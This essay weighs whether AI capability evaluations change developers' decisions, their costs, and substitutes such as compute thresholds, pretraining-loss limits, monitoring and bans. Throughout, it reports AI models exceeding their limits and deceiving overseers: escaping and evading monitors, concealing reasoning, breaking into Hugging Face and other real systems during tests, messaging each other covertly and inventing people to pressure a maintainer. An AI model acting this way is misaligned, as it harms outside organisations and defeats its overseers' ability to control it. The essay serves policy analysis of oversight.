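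The policy's minimum requirements left out the ability that worried Anthropic most. Defenders of thresholds can rightly reply that companies are free to do more than a policy requires, but Anthropic's decision was entirely at its discretion, and nothing obliged it to choose the same way next time. Thresholds are supposed to create that obligation, so the case is evidence that they were badly drawn, not that they are unnecessary.

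Anthropic's formal tests may have mattered less than its open-ended ones. It ran two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CyberGym, and a test on the Firefox 147 browser. Mowshowitz skipped this part of the system card in his review because he thought the results amounted to "yes" and that readers should look elsewhere to learn what the model could do. Anthropic explained its decision by citing the discovery of real flaws rather than a score. Unlike a null result, a working attack settles whether the model has the ability.

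Staff had also been using the model for six weeks when Anthropic announced its decision. An engineer who asked it to check code could have noticed the same ability. If so, the company needed a period of internal use before release, and may have learned little more from a formal evaluation. But asking a model to look for unknown flaws and then checking what it finds is also a capability evaluation, even without a score. The case therefore gives more support to expert searches than to benchmarks.

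Anthropic had made a smaller decision earlier, when signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. The model passed the review, which Anthropic would probably not have held for a weaker model.

### Smaller changes to safeguards

In November 2026 OpenAI found that two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse after seeing these results. This meets the conditions about as well as an outsider could hope, since the result came first, OpenAI cited it, and nothing else obviously explains the change. But the tests measured how well the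 safeguards worked, so this is evidence for testing in general and only indirectly for testing capabilities.

It is less clear whether results have changed decisions in biology. In his reply, Amodei explained Anthropic's strict filters by "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and by potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons, which the company had blocked. Anthropic keeps the filters even though they block enough legitimate research that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. But it first switched on such filters in 2025 as a precaution, when its evidence was ambiguous, and even suspected attempts at misuse would be a good reason to keep them whatever the trials had found. The trials may have helped to keep the filters strict, but Amodei's explanation implies that they played a larger role.

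Outside evaluators have also prompted changes. After METR and Redwood Research found ways for AI agents to escape OpenAI's internal monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched its safeguards (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). Neither group verified the repairs, and no release depended on them, so this case doesn't refute the adviser's charge. But that charge doesn't mean companies ignore outside evaluators.

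### What followed METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that risks from its models are low. These reviews first affected the reports themselves. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit sabotage, and then a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of automated research, and it later updated its review. Opus 4.6 was already on the market by then, so METR could at most improve the argument for a decision Anthropic had already made.

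The October review assessed the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. In August Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", the Japanese trade site ITmedia (2026) reported. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that "low" was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

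This gives evidence about capabilities a large role. If the risk is low mostly because the models cannot do enough damage, someone has to keep checking that this is still true. A defender of capability evaluations could fairly cite the review as a case where nothing else in the safety argument was strong enough to replace them. But by the same reasoning, the reassurance will stop holding as models become able to do more damage.

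The terms of the review are also relevant to the adviser's complaint about independence. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about this review but is weaker evidence about such arrangements in general, because the public might never learn of a review that a company vetoed.

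In November METR published a second assessment, based on much deeper access. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared sixteen weeks after that date, a long delay for an early warning.

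The underlying question was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most, though not necessarily all, of the acceleration to AI doing research. In April Anthropic had described its threshold as compressing two years of progress into one, a twofold speed-up. It revised the threshold in August. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. A reader could reasonably disagree with Cotra, because the range is wide and some of the speed-up may have other causes.

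Anthropic did not announce a pause in response. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised new steps on safety and security and a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended Anthropic's many redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

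On 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, while METR was still working and almost two months before it published. Interim findings might have influenced him, but so might many other things, which makes it hard to credit METR with Anthropic's wider change of tone. The new safety steps that McCandlish promised would be a better test. Outsiders could judge whether the assessment changed anything if Anthropic said which steps it took because of METR's findings and what it had planned before.

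### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources for a widening gap between the power of AI and human control of it. Many employees doubted that the strongest internal models could be released to the public safely. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use and whether to continue training new ones at all.

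These employees had seen how the models behaved in tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that some models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations that seemed meant to satisfy human monitors, and that sources described some systems as difficult or at times impossible to control. Results like these have clearly changed what some people inside the companies believe, but it is less clear whether they have changed what the companies do. The statements from both companies concern what might happen. OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

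Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic did not tie the delay to a particular result, and a company might take such a step because of a break-in, a forecast or a test.

If one of the companies keeps a finished model internal, the four conditions will be hard to apply. The employees worried mainly about control and deception. The Hugging Face break-in had made those worries vivid without any evaluator reporting a score. Capability tests would have contributed by showing how much damage an uncontrolled model could do. Keeping the model internal would also be a weaker response than it sounds. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because staff and other AI systems would still use it.

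### When alarming results lead to nothing

Leicht worried mainly that each alarming result that has no effect on a release makes the next one easier to ignore. He thought evaluators faced a dilemma. If their results showed serious danger, releasing the models anyway was scandalous, and evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop. If the results only showed where the technology was heading, the dramatic presentation was misleading and people would remember it. Leicht believed the results at the time were of the second kind. He expected sceptics to argue later that evaluators had worried about o1, OpenAI had released it, and nothing had gone wrong.

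Suppose an official gives even odds to two views of the warnings. On the first, each flagged model has a 20% chance of causing visible harm if the developer releases it unchanged. On the second, the warnings mean nothing and the flagged models will cause no visible harm. After five flagged releases without harm, the chance that the first view is right falls to about 25%. That conclusion is sensible if the warnings were about those five models. If they were about models two years away, five harmless releases were expected on both views, and the official should still give them even odds. So evaluators who leave it unclear which kind of warning they are giving can lose credibility undeservedly.

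Another reader of the LessWrong essay worried that people who hear that a model cannot yet cause a catastrophe may relax, and later regret not having taken AI more seriously. If so, evaluations do change decisions, sometimes for the worse. The reader gave no examples, but one would be a government that puts off preparing because an evaluation found no dangerous capability.

Events in 2026 count against a strong version of Leicht's argument. After years in which evaluation results had little visible effect, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI restricted Astra. Both models had broken into real software, which is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score. Leicht had complained that many results allow opposite readings because critics can say the model misbehaved only when prompted to, but that objection is weak against a working attack on a current browser.

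The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret. OpenAI rated the model Critical for hacking, and it was the first model OpenAI had released that reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. It showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. This may have been because people had got used to the Critical rating, or because OpenAI had already built most of what the rating required. OpenAI's response to the next alarming result would help show which explanation is right, since only a company that still takes the rating seriously would add protection in proportion to the new danger. OpenAI says it has done this for hacking, but Mowshowitz saw no plan to fix the model's evasion of monitors.

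David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, resigned in October. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as writing that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Few people were better placed to see what happened to test results after they were written up. But Robinson mostly blamed the companies' culture and did not argue that the tests were uninformative.

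Leicht proposed that evaluation results should lead to a recommendation, on a scale from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Evaluators might not want to make the recommendation themselves, since it requires judging what risk is acceptable, so he suggested that a neutral body could make it instead. He also proposed that each result be labelled as concerning either the current model or future ones.

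The adviser's charge would be much easier to check if outside evaluators recommended limits on models more often. If they had recommended limits on ten models and companies had released all ten without those limits, the charge would have strong support. It would be wrong if companies had usually complied, even though no law forced them to. At present evaluators rarely make such recommendations, so companies often have nothing definite to follow or ignore.

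## What evaluations cost and whether anything could replace them

Deciding whether evaluations are worth running requires knowing what they cost. The public figures are incomplete, and most include other costs as well.

### Computing, money and time

Anthropic reported that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026), this covered evaluations, alignment research and the study of models' inner workings. Anthropic gave no separate figure for evaluations, but they took less than 6% unless it counts some capability tests under another heading. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic considered the estimate conservative, and that computing power is an imperfect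 measure because some safety research depends more on people.

The British government announced an additional £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This figure overstates the cost of capability tests, because the institute also studies safeguards. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for a biosecurity initiative in the same package. Part of that money will pay for a laboratory that detects and tracks biological threats, which a government could fund instead of more tests.

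For trials with people, the published figures on resources are mostly numbers of people and amounts of time. The largest laboratory trial of AI help in biology involved 153 participants for eight weeks, and the testers in the sandbagging game spent 240 person-hours on five models.

Computing costs for tests of long tasks could rise quickly. The UK AI Security Institute compared 289 software and hacking tasks and found that AI agents need more tokens to solve tasks that take people longer. Suppose tokens cost £10 per million, and an evaluator tries 100 hacking tasks five times each with the institute's larger budget of 50 million tokens per attempt. This would cost £250,000, a small amount for a leading developer. But if the tasks have to double in length every 45 days to keep up with the models, and token use grows in proportion, the same tests would cost about £64 million a year later. Falling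 token prices or a smaller set of tasks would reduce the cost.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. OpenAI's finding about Astra delayed that model by at most four weeks, and no company has said what a week of delay costs it. People often also cite the risk that foreign rivals will catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If all American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would also learn from them later, so the gap might barely change. That wouldn't help a company that waited alone while its American rivals released their models.

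### Damage done during tests

In 2026, AI models damaged other people's systems during evaluations. The most serious case was the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI found that its models had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. The models also took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

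None of this raised the models' scores. Most already had the answers, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other during the incident. OpenAI now trains models to stop, or ask for help, when a task looks impossible. It also requires that its stronger models' written reasoning be monitored in all such tests. It calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

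OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to three organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the security company Irregular had left a connection open. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

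The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs, and concluded that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs its models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had also broken into a real website during a test at Irregular.

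AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in which the UK institute deliberately gave models internet access, to imitate the conditions of a real attacker. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm. It now requires a reason for giving a model internet access in a hacking test, and is building monitors that can block actions during a test.

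### Whether testing or building caused the damage

Testing clearly contributed, because evaluators had removed safeguards, told the models to attack something and sometimes set tasks the models could not solve. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what happened. When OpenAI later ran the same kind of test with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions, its models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold.

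But the behaviour began in training, not in the tests. OpenAI's models had started leaving each other unauthorised messages during training in May, two months before the break-in. The Straits Times also reports that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health statistics website during training. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them online, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A company that cancelled its hacking tests would still train such models and let its staff use them.

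Hugging Face would probably have escaped that particular attack if OpenAI had not run the test, so the damage should be counted as a harm of testing. But cancelling the tests would have removed only one occasion for the behaviour, not the tendency towards it. Better containment would have prevented much of the damage, though it is expensive. OpenAI wrote that its new security work came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a figure.

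AISI called what it saw "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". This is a reasonable point about the value of what it learned, but the harm should be weighed against that value. If harm done by a test counts only as a success for testing, no test could ever be judged too harmful. Much of the harm also falls on outsiders, so a developer that considers only harm to itself will test too carelessly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face break-in to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

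Developers could measure how much of the problem comes from testing by comparing a model's hourly rate of unauthorised actions in tests with its rate in ordinary internal work. If the rates were similar, the tests would add little risk of their own.

### The burden of proof

The ControlAI adviser alleges two larger harms, neither of them financial. One is that evaluations shift the burden of proof from companies to the public. In 2023 leading AI researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagreed about how likely this was and when it might happen. The adviser argues that, given this warning, companies should have to prove that their research will not kill everyone before they are allowed to continue it. Evaluators, in the adviser's view, instead let companies continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous.

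One reader of the adviser's essay replied that the public already had this burden. In common-law countries, companies may do whatever no law forbids, so anyone who wants a restriction has to persuade legislators. Evaluators did not create that situation, and their results can help people change it.

A test can also fit either arrangement, because who bears the burden depends on what happens when the result is unclear. Under Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4, an unclear result meant stronger safeguards, so the burden fell on the company. The adviser could fairly respond that Anthropic wrote this rule and could rewrite it. That objection applies to voluntary rules, though, and a law could impose the same rule with the same tests.

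The charge would be much stronger if a government had been about to demand proof of safety but settled for evaluations instead, and the adviser did not name one that had.

### Effort taken from regulation

The other alleged drawback is that evaluations have drawn money and talented people away from campaigns for binding laws. One reader who broadly agreed thought the money given to evaluators would have done more good at an organisation that publicises alarming AI behaviour.

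Some laws have been weak for other reasons. Transformer reports that an early version of California's SB 53 would have required developers' reports on the risks of using their models internally to be made public. Companies fiercely opposed this requirement, and it was dropped during negotiations. Developers now send these reports privately to a state office, which cannot make a company change anything. Lobbying explains this outcome better than a shortage of campaigners does, although more campaigners might have resisted the lobbying.

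Legislators have also used events from testing to support new laws, though not always in the way evaluators intended. On 23 July 2026 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would let the government order large developers to slow or shut down their most powerful models. They cited the Hugging Face break-in. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the incident, so they were using the break-in to support a bill that already existed. The bill's reporting rules would also exempt events that occur during structured testing, as this one did. The episode fits Ngo's expectation that incidents would drive action better than evaluation results.

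Funders of evaluations could provide better evidence about crowding out by publishing the best proposals they turned down. The charge would have real support if many of these were for work on legislation, but little if most were for other technical research.

### Limits on computing power

The most direct way to test whether evaluations are necessary is to look for a substitute. One candidate is a threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties for models above $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models above $10^{25}$. A developer knows this number without testing the model, and the model cannot lower it by underperforming.

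However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. A threshold at that level would have missed most of a leading company's models in the year when Claude models found flaws in major operating systems and broke into real organisations, although the most dangerous models may have been among the exceptions.

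Part of the problem is that developers have found ways to add ability with less computing power. OpenAI's o1 was much better at reasoning than GPT-4o, yet Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the extra training in reasoning probably took less than 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4o's initial training. A limit set 10% above the computing power used to train GPT-4o would therefore probably have let o1 through.

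Thresholds of this kind also depend on capability tests, because without them a regulator has no good way to set a threshold or to tell when it has become too high. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computing power as a first filter to decide which models regulators and companies should examine. Developers might have to take precautions with models above the threshold, but could drop them if they later proved unnecessary. Capability evaluations would help to decide which safeguards a model ultimately needed.

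Researchers could check whether the filter is good enough on its own by setting a threshold using models from before a certain date, applying it to later models, and counting how many dangerous ones it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged. If it made no more errors than the companies' tests did, it would work as well as they do and cost almost nothing.

### Extrapolation from general ability

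In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each token $x_i$ after seeing the ones before it. Better predictions give a lower loss.

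OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. This finding is a useful warning about the pace of progress, and it didn't require testing for any dangerous ability.

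It is less useful for deciding which model is dangerous. In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan compared the loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The figures come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
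| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which had beaten most expert virologists on written questions. Most of o3's advantage came from later training, which the loss does not measure. Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies' figures are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and use different data. Someone also had to test the models to find out which abilities appeared at which level of loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody had predicted this.

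The general index handles these four models better, but it consists of capability tests. Parts of Kaplan's own proposal are also capability tests. The proposal combines such benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based inside companies, and a delay before companies use a new model to build its successor.

General tests might still replace specialised ones. Before each release, a developer could use the model's general score to predict its results on biology and hacking tests. If the predictions always put the model on the correct side of each threshold, the specialised tests would not change any decision, and the developer could stop paying for them. It would need to resume them if it began removing dangerous material from the training data, because a model with a high general score could then be weak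 in biology.

### Monitoring after release

Developers can also release a model, watch how people use it and respond to what they find. Anthropic caught the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign this way, but only after they had broken into a handful of organisations. Companies can recover from most data thefts, but catching someone after they have made a biological weapon would be too late. It is also impossible to monitor a model that people run on their own computers.

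Evidence from real use can settle some questions that a developer's tests leave open. METR found Anthropic's report on automated research inadequate but agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research since its release. The other reason was METR's own test results, so even this conclusion did not rest on monitoring alone.

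Monitoring can cover far more activity than tests do. In August 2026, Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by its internal research and engineering agents and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Only about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Data from real use can also correct test results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative, and OpenAI uses both kinds of evidence.

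Monitoring relies on at least one capability test, because a developer has to know whether the model can evade the monitor. Apart from that, companies could compare monitoring with capability tests fairly directly by paying teams to pursue forbidden goals through ordinary customer accounts and counting how many teams the monitors stopped before they succeeded. If the monitors stopped nearly all of them, for less than the tests cost, monitoring would be a good substitute for tests of abilities whose misuse takes many steps, but still a poor one where a single success would be catastrophic.

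### A ban

A government could instead forbid companies from building more capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with a temporary, mandatory pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce this by making companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. Inspectors would have to check what the computers were doing, but would not have to measure any model's abilities.

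A pause from April 2026 would probably have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because in May and June OpenAI was still training the model mainly responsible. It would not have prevented all of Anthropic's incidents, since the earliest happened in April and one of the models involved was Claude Opus 4.7.

A government would need tests to decide when to start or end a pause in AI development. The AI Futures Project discusses which capability levels would make a pause desirable. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes slowing down only if automated AI research passes thresholds that experts have set beforehand. Someone would have to measure whether a model or company had reached those levels. A permanent ban on all further training would avoid the need for such measurements, but ending a temporary ban requires some evidence that it is safe to resume.

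A ban could reduce risk more than testing does, so the main doubt is whether its drawbacks would be smaller. IFP lists faster economic growth and new medical treatments among the benefits that a slowdown could delay. ChinaTalk expects limits on American companies' computing or research methods to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. A pause of a few months would make it possible to measure some of the effects, such as lost revenue and any change in the gap with China. If the drawbacks turned out to be smaller than the expense of testing plus the harm that tests fail to prevent, the ban would be the better choice.

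### Strict safeguards for every model

The last alternative to evaluations is to treat every new model as dangerous and protect it accordingly. In May 2025 this would have meant putting the ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4 as well as Opus 4. Anthropic would not have needed to work out whether either model had crossed the threshold, but Sonnet 4's users would have had more of their harmless requests refused.

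The developer still has to decide how strict the safeguards must be. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. A rule that every model must have the best available safeguards would have allowed the release of both, because the better safeguards did not exist when Sol came out. To know whether 91.5% is acceptable, OpenAI has to know how much damage a user could do with the requests that get through, and it learned that largely by testing Astra's hacking ability. Strict safeguards for every model can therefore replace the tests that sort models into dangerous and harmless, but they cannot as easily replace the tests that show when even the best safeguards are too weak.

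The choice between testing models to see which ones need strict safeguards and applying those safeguards to all of them comes down to cost. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but did not say how often. A developer could measure the cost of such interruptions by taking a weaker model it already considers harmless and turning on the strict safeguards for a random half of the model's users for a few months. If the developer lost less business among those users than it would spend on tests to exempt the model, it should stop running those tests and leave the safeguards on.
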